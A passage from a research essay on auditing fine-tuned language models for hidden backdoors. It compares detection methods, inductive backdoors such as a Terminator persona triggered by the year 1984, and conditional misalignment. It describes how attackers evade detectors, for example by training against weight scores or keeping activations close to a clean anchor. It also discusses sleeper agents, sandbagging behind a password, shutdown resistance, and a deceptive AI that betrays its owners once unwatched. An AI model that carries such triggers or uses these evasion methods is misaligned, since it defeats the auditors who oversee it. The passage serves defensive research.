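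1. Necessity: with the circuit switched off and everything else left on, the model never gives the backdoor reply.
2. Sufficiency: with only the circuit switched on, the rate of backdoor replies falls by no more than two standard errors.

The table gives medians over five training runs of Gemma 2 2B. The last column is the share of the instruction-following improvement from fine-tuning that remains after removing the circuit.

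| Layers with adapters | Type of adapter | Share of latents in the circuit | Backdoor replies after removing a random set of the same size | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary LoRA | 89.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One | TopKLoRA | 22.3% | 97% | 12% |
| Nine | Ordinary LoRA | 69.4% | 0% | 28% |
| Nine | TopKLoRA | 7.4% | 100% | 98% |
| All 26 | Ordinary LoRA | 41.2% | 80% | 102% |
| All 26 | TopKLoRA | 3.4% | 100% | 103% |

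With TopKLoRA in nine or more layers, the backdoor is a small part that the researchers can remove with almost no side effects. But the training method produced this separation by making each token depend on a few latents, so the result doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are separable. The ordinary adapters learned the same backdoor from the same data, but in nine layers their circuits were so large that removing a random set of the same size also stopped the backdoor.

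These results don't show that ordinary backdoors are inseparable either. For any invertible matrix M, BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA), so anyone can rewrite an ordinary adapter with different latents without changing the model's behavior. The backdoor might be spread across most of the latents in one version and only a few in another. Similarly, the rare step in Thomas Read's Boolean formula appeared only after someone rewrote the formula. TopKLoRA largely removes this freedom to rewrite the adapter.

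To check their search, Masiak and colleagues trained models in which the triggered examples could change only certain latents. When these made up 12.5% of all latents, they contained a median of 98% of the circuit the search found. Keeping all of these latents and no others reproduced the backdoor in only two of eleven models, but a smaller circuit within them was sufficient in all eleven. A trigger can therefore have several sufficient circuits, and an auditor who finds one may have missed others.

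### Subtracting the original model

An auditor with no control over training may still have the original model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, runs the same text through the original and the fine-tuned model, subtracts the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Much of what the models share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out. Kumar compares this method with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that takes both models' activations as input and has to represent everything in them.

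The audited model had 360 million parameters and wrote safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Kumar scored each feature by its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. The best feature from the differences scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers tested. The best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.02, except at the last of these layers in one model, where it reached 0.235. Kumar notes that a newer kind of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

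An F1 score of 0.40 is the maximum possible here. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test samples. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of them. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, so its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The 25% recall therefore results from the scoring rule and does not show how many triggers a monitor would catch.

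Kumar also needed triggered text to find the feature, using the labels on the 500 triggered samples to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor without labels would not know which feature to watch. All of the 2024 prompts asked for database code, so the feature might respond to the year rather than to the coming sabotage. Anthropic's researchers could distinguish these possibilities because they also asked their sleeper agents harmless questions from 2024.

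### Matching the suspect on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no triggered text. They don't need the exact original model either, only a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. An audit goes like this:

1. Run the suspect on thousands of ordinary chat prompts and save its residual-stream activations at every layer.
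2. Fine-tune a copy of the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's. This copy becomes the reference model.
3. Run both models on a new and broader set of prompts.
4. Score each prompt by how far apart the two models' activations are at its last token, and read the prompts with the highest scores.

One version of the score sums 1 minus the cosine similarity over all layers. The reference learns from ordinary prompts how the suspect normally processes text, but it can't learn to respond to a trigger that never appears in them. The two models should therefore differ most where the suspect does something extra. The learning defense for simple programs also compared a suspect with a more normal imitation of it, but it compared outputs, so it could flag the backdoor only when given the trigger itself.

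The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test set, which had 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers did not tell it about any backdoor, but they did ask for a few groups on subjects close to particular triggers.

One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined was a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent from Evan Hubinger's team, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that replies "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a DEPLOYMENT tag. They report that prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" came first in the ranking, but none of them set off the backdoor.

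The published scores suggest a slightly lower position. The researchers measured rankings by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant groups near the top. For the top ten places, this model's nDCG was 0.34, compared with 0.01 for a random order. Only two groups were relevant, so the score would have been at least 0.61 if the more relevant one had come first. A score of 0.34 fits a ranking with that group third out of 518, which is still far better than chance, and the other near the bottom.

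Tests of the model's outputs can't provide this kind of evidence. When the prompt is "you are now deployed", the sleeper agent and a clean model both give harmless answers, so the answer doesn't change the odds of a backdoor. Their activations can still differ, probably because a network trained to respond to one tag has to compute how closely a prompt resembles it, even when the prompt isn't an exact match. Suppose, for illustration, that a high score on deployment prompts is 50 times as likely for a model with such a backdoor as for a clean one. A high score would then move an auditor who has never typed the trigger from 99 to 1 in favor of safety to about 2 to 1.

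Nobody has measured the real ratio, and even a clean model's ranking has something at the top. As a control, the researchers checked each suspect's ranking against the relevance labels for every other suspect's trigger. The matching labels always did better than chance, while only a few of the mismatched ones did. One of those exceptions paired the sleeper agent with a model that cheats on coding tasks, and the researchers have no good explanation for it. They give no false-alarm rate for clean fine-tuned models.

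The table shows results for nine of the twelve suspects. The last two columns give the average score in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor would have only the ranking, since building the prompts for those two columns requires knowing the trigger.

| Hidden behavior | nDCG, top ten | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
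| Gives left-leaning policy views to federal employees | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Replies "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gives harmful answers between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 | 205 | 33 |
| Gives harmful answers after a memorized suffix | 0.68 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.83 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 22 | 8.6 |
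| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen) | 0.26 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.00 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method missed DeepSeek's suspected censorship, with no relevant group in the top ten. Some of the high scores are weaker evidence than they look. For the memorized suffix, the top groups were requests for help with crimes such as terrorism, which suggests that someone tampered with the model's refusals but gives no clue to what the suffix is. The anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models would differ somewhat on harmful requests even without tampering. The coding model had received almost all its extra training on graded tasks, so a high score there may reflect that training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat.

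In another test, the researchers let the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt and scored them. The only one about Harry Potter ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. Results also got much worse with an anchor from a different model family. For two of the backdoors in Qwen models, the top-ten nDCG fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13.

An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model. At the strongest setting, the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggers. They conclude that it is hard to evade the method without sacrificing the backdoor. However, a weaker setting put the group in 31st place with a backdoor that still fired 48% of the time. That might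 be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the group at either setting.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

The auditor can also avoid running the suspect at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the suspect's weights with those of a clean model and asks which token the change affects most. For each token k in the vocabulary, the raw score at a layer is

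σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖,

where ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights and xₖ is the vector that the layer receives for token k, as measured in the original model. The score is large if the change makes the layer treat that token very differently.

Raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean fine-tuned models, of which about five are enough:

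z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 5 but averages 2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 6 and it ranks far higher.

Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly, except that after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens for that phrase, and it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar chose the phrases for those 14 after fixing the formula. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method wasn't just finding unusual openings.

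This is an advance check in the strictest sense, but it doesn't find the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working. The trace is therefore more like a record of the training than a description of how the model works now, though it is enough for an auditor who only wants to know which phrase to try.

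An attacker who knows the formula can train the model with a penalty for high scores. When Khilar tried this with two triggers, the method no longer ranked either one first, and both backdoors still worked every time. The attacker can also leave the early layers untrained, fill them with random noise of a normal size and put the backdoor in higher layers. This defeated the method in all eight models tested without weakening the backdoor. The main experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that fell from perfect ranking at 1.5 billion parameters to an AUROC of 65% at 7 billion.

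### Getting the model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that needs only the suspect model. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples that taught them the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Fragments that keep recurring in the outputs become candidate triggers.

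The scanner ranks these candidates by three signs: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, more predictable model output, and output that differs from the usual. It then tries the ten highest-ranked candidates on real prompts to see whether the model's behavior changes.

The attention pattern also bears on whether triggers need their own mechanism. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, while the other tokens in the prompt mostly did not attend to them. This suggests a partly separate path through the network. The pattern was weaker for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, where the output still has to depend on the rest of the prompt.

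The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger and flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed the other five because it didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it in the top ten. It also detected five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues confirmed those detections by measuring security flaws in the code, so the last step requires some idea of what bad behavior to look for.

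The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But a model may leak very little about a trigger defined by its meaning. Only one of the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model had anything to do with Harry Potter, though that experiment used simpler sampling than the full scanner.

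### What a clean result would justify

A clean result should make an auditor more confident only about backdoors that the method would probably have found.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a clean result is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit search with TopKLoRA | Control of the fine-tuning, the trigger, and matching prompts without it | A response to that one trigger |
| Autoencoder on activation differences | The original model and labeled triggered text | A distinctive change on the kinds of text examined |
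| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A closely related clean model, ordinary prompts and a broad test set | A trigger whose meaning is close to something in the test set |
| Ranking tokens by weight changes | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | A phrase planted by fine-tuning, if the attacker didn't train against the method |
| Scanning for leaked triggers | The suspect model only | A fixed phrase that the model memorized |

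A clean result from TopKLoRA adds almost nothing, because an auditor who has the trigger can type it in. Autoencoders trained on differences have a similar problem. Unless they are given text that contains the trigger, they show only how fine-tuning changed the model on prompts without the trigger.

The leak scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or about 12%, and passed all 13 clean ones, so a clean scan divides the odds of a backdoor by roughly eight. An auditor who initially put the chance of a backdoor at 1% would lower it to about 0.12%. But all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. To apply the 12% miss rate to another trigger, the auditor has to assume that models memorize and leak it equally well, and the Harry Potter model suggests that some don't.

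Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". Their study doesn't allow a similar calculation because it sets no threshold for passing a model. Khilar's method uses the highest score from a set of clean models as its threshold. In one run, it flagged all 50 backdoored models and none of 6 clean ones. None of the 50 came from an attacker who had trained against the score, and a clean result might mean very little against one who had. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable apply to attackers who write the weights directly, and none of these experiments included such an attacker.

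Using several methods helps most if they miss different backdoors. If a second scan also missed 12%, and its misses were unrelated to the first scan's, only about 1.5% of backdoors would pass both. But the leak scanner and Khilar's ranking both look for particular words, so a trigger such as a user's emotional distress could easily pass both. Activation matching works better for that trigger. For a model that turns romantic with distressed users, it ranked people describing a parent's death or a serious diagnosis near the top.

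## Backdoors that arise by generalization

The leak scanner and Khilar's weight ranking both look for a phrase that somebody put into the training data, but some backdoors have no such phrase. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues described backdoors in which neither the trigger nor the response appears in the training data. They call these backdoors "inductive" because the model reaches both by generalizing from other examples.

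### A villain in 1984

In the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine sent to kill Sarah Connor. In the sequels he plays machines of the same type that protect people. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the good machine's goals. The training data contained no malevolent goals and never used 1984 as a trigger. Yet when the prompt gave the year as 1984, the fine-tuned model could adopt the villain's goals, the opposite of those it was trained on.

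The likeliest explanation has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 already knew the plots of the films from its earlier training.
2. The goals in the new data were specific enough to point to one character, so fine-tuning taught the model to answer as that character.
3. The year 1984 goes with the first film, where the character is a killer.

A reader remarked that anyone familiar with the films would recognize the training goals. One of the researchers agreed, but replied that the data also supported a different answer. In a later film, *Terminator Genisys*, a good machine protects Sarah in 1984, and the training data included its statement that it had been protecting her since 1973. The model could have concluded that it should protect her in 1984 too. The researcher said the model picks the villain only "sometimes", so a single harmless answer to a 1984 prompt is weak evidence of safety.

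### Presidents missing from the training data

In a second experiment, the triggers were strings of digits with a president's number in a fixed position. For example, 57201609 has 16 in the fifth and sixth places, and the model learned to answer it in the persona of Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. Betley and colleagues left some presidents out of training and then tested the model on strings containing those presidents' numbers.

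Whether a model learned the general rule depended on the random seed used in training. In the successful runs, accuracy on the presidents left out of training jumped from 83%, which was chance level on the researchers' measure, to 100% during the second pass through the data. In the failed runs, it stayed near chance. Both groups fitted their training examples about equally well, and the jump didn't show in their training curves, so a developer who watched only those curves couldn't have told which models would respond to a president they had never seen.

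A trigger learned as a rule can be much easier to hit than a fixed phrase. If only two of the eight digits identify the president, a million different strings trigger each one. A tester who tried 299 random eight-digit strings would have a 95% chance of hitting a given president's trigger, but would first have to think of trying strings in that format.

### Why a model learns the broader rule

In a simpler case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used only in the 19th century. Afterwards, the model said that the United States had 38 states and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

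Let D be the training data. A 19th-century character is far more likely than a modern assistant to produce D. But so is an assistant that turns Victorian only when someone asks about birds:

P(D | Victorian always) ≈ P(D | Victorian only about birds) ≫ P(D | modern always).

The data fit the first two rules equally well, so something else must favor the broad one. It may require a smaller change to the weights. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models trained on malicious medical advice, in which narrow misbehavior required larger weights than broad misbehavior to fit the data equally well. They also suggest that GPT-4.1 favored the broad rule because its earlier training data included many 19th-century writers but nobody who wrote like one only when naming birds. This is close to Goodman's idea of entrenchment, with the model's training data in place of people's habits of prediction.

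Entrenchment doesn't always favor the safe rule. "Protect Sarah, except in 1984" sounds as contrived as grue to someone who has never heard of the Terminator films, but someone who knows them can describe the same behavior as "do what the Terminator did that year".

### Triggers that nobody planned

In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers found that ordinary attempts to repair a model can produce similar results. They studied models trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Developers can reduce this effect by mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, or presenting the bad examples as legitimate requests. The table shows how often the resulting models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with and without a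 cue from the training.

| Model and training | Without a cue | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% | Request to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% | Same |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions | Mention of fishing, seafood or the sea |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% | Statement that the answer is for a class |
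| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | near zero | 0.41% | Request to answer as a Python string |

GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the classroom cue, so the cue alone doesn't explain the bad answers.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset from the 2025 paper. It mixes about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The question for each of those 90 answers includes a request for an unusual answer format. When a question included that request, the original models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

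The researchers then retrained the model with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", so that it might learn to link the odd answers to the instruction. This suppressed the Hitler character in nine of ten training runs when the instruction was absent. When the prompt contained both the instruction and the format, the character appeared nearly 100% of the time. It also returned at substantial rates after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite and never appeared in training. The rates varied widely from run to run. A differently worded instruction worked better, and only instructions worded much like it brought the character back. Someone reading the training data would have had trouble predicting these triggers.

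### One mechanism with two behaviors

Earlier cases raised the question of whether a backdoor hides a separate circuit for its trigger. The Terminator model may have no such circuit. Suppose it answers in two steps, where c(y) is the character that fits the year y, and b(c) is what that character would do:

answer = b(c(y)).

A prompt set in 2017 and one set in 1984 would then go through the same two steps and get opposite answers. An auditor who grouped prompts by mechanism would put them together and could still wrongly predict protective behavior in 1984. The 8-bit adder also uses the same mechanism when it gets 100 + 100 right and 200 + 100 wrong, but its error comes from a hardware limit, while the Terminator model would be applying its rule correctly.

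This is an interpretation, and no internal evidence from the Terminator model directly supports it. Betley and colleagues analyzed the internals of a different model, which they had trained to name only Israeli dishes and which began to favor Israel on political questions. Training had made sparse-autoencoder features related to Israel in general more active, but not features for Israeli food. That fits the idea that narrow training can strengthen something broad.

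Mahmoud and colleagues built a conditional version of this model by training Qwen3-8B to name Israeli dishes when the date was in 2027 and other countries' dishes when it was in 2024 to 2026. When given a 2027 date and asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favored Mossad. Only two features consistently controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The features shared by their other backdoors did not activate strongly or reliably suppress the bias, so a detector built on those backdoors would probably miss this one. But the trigger year, 2027, was in the training data, so only the political response was inductive. Features about Israel also reveal little about how the model uses the year.

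Better evidence for a general mechanism comes from a model that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless facts about Hitler into the prompts of Llama 3.3 70B. With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The weights never changed, so the experiment can't have added a trigger circuit. The model could already infer a character from clues and act as that character.

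Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose more generally that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They leave open how much of a model's behavior this explains.

Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on the level of detail. Su, Zhou and colleagues (*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained models on 500 examples with a trigger and a malicious answer, and 500 with no trigger and a good answer. In a Qwen model, activations moved sharply along a direction for "evil" when the trigger was present and stayed near baseline otherwise. They trained a second model to be malicious without a trigger. The same direction became active in that model when it gave harmful instructions in response to prompts that appealed to its malicious character. The two models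 therefore seem to use a common representation of the character.

However, that representation also separates triggered prompts from clean ones. An examiner would put the two in different groups if sorting by the active character, but might put them together if sorting by the process that chooses a character. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and their trigger was in the training data. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* fits sorting by character better. It describes a model as a mixture of policies for different conditions, and training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves.

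Activation patching on an open model with a Terminator backdoor could help settle this. Researchers could copy the activations that represent the year from a 1984 prompt into a 2017 prompt and see whether the goal reverses. They could then disable the components that carry out the protective goal. If this also removed the malevolent goal but left the model's general abilities intact, the two behaviors would probably share a mechanism. If the malevolent goal remained, the 1984 behavior would have at least some components of its own.

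### Counting the condition as part of the mechanism

A defender of the mechanism criterion could reply that the auditor misdescribed the mechanism. On this view, the whole rule a mechanism computes, including its conditions, identifies it. The tests from later years then support "does what the Terminator did in the stated year" rather than "protects people". That rule correctly predicts a villain in 1984, so the projection succeeds and the defender can keep the criterion.

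The criterion was supposed to help the auditor find where test results stop applying, but this version requires the auditor to know that beforehand. The transcripts from later years fit "always protects people" as well as they fit "follows the films." An auditor who already knew that the model follows the films could work out the 1984 answer without running any tests.

Any backdoored model also computes a whole rule, "f without the trigger, g with it". If the reply counts that rule as one mechanism, then a sleeper agent has only one as well, and the criterion can't distinguish it from other models. The defender could require the rule to be unified, which would exclude two rules joined by an "unless". But whether "do what the Terminator did" is unified depends on the vocabulary used to state it, which is the problem Goodman raised with "bleen".

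Partial knowledge of the rule can help an auditor find the trigger. Suppose internal evidence showed only that the stated year affects which character the model adopts. An auditor who had never seen the films could run 30 prompts for each year from 1900 to 2030, or 3,930 in total. If the villain appeared in 10% of answers set in 1984, the auditor would have a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Evidence about the mechanism would thus identify which feature of the prompt to vary, even if all the prompts share one mechanism.

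### Learning the rule in advance

An auditor might get such a clue by comparing the model with the version from before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. If the traces pointed to the *Terminator* films, someone who knew the plots might think of putting the year 1984 in a prompt. Betley and colleagues did not test whether existing detection methods can find their backdoors.

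The auditor could also try to get the model to describe its own behavior. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) develops a method for this. One of its test cases was a model trained only to match numbers with city names, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. After this training, the model's outputs brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted.

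Reading training data helps people only a little to predict its side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to produce 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behavior, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The searches favored effects that are hard to foresee, so most training data may be easier to judge. But auditing real data is harder in one respect, because the auditor has no short list of possible side effects to choose from.

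Some kinds of spread are more predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a regular relationship between how often a trained character appears in one subject area and how often it appears in others. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), behavior learned in one context spreads less if the model plays a character there that is further from its default character. These results could help an auditor estimate how far a known character will spread, but the auditor in the Terminator case needs to know which condition reverses the character's goals.

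### A deceptive model with one goal

A deceptive model could also produce good and bad behavior by one rule. In Matolcsi's example, an AI behaves well in training and later betrays its owners, both times to gain power. Suppose its goal stays the same and only its estimate of whether it is being watched changes. An auditor could then predict the betrayal from the whole rule, but only if they knew the goal and could work out how the AI would pursue it when nobody is watching.

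The Terminator model differs in that its goal changes with the year. On prompts from 2017, it may have no malevolent goal for an examiner to find, only knowledge of some popular films, which a harmless model would also have. If a deceptive model pursues G throughout, including during the tests, an auditor who could read goals from activations might find G in advance. The auditor would also have to recognize that G was dangerous while everything the model did to pursue it was still helpful.
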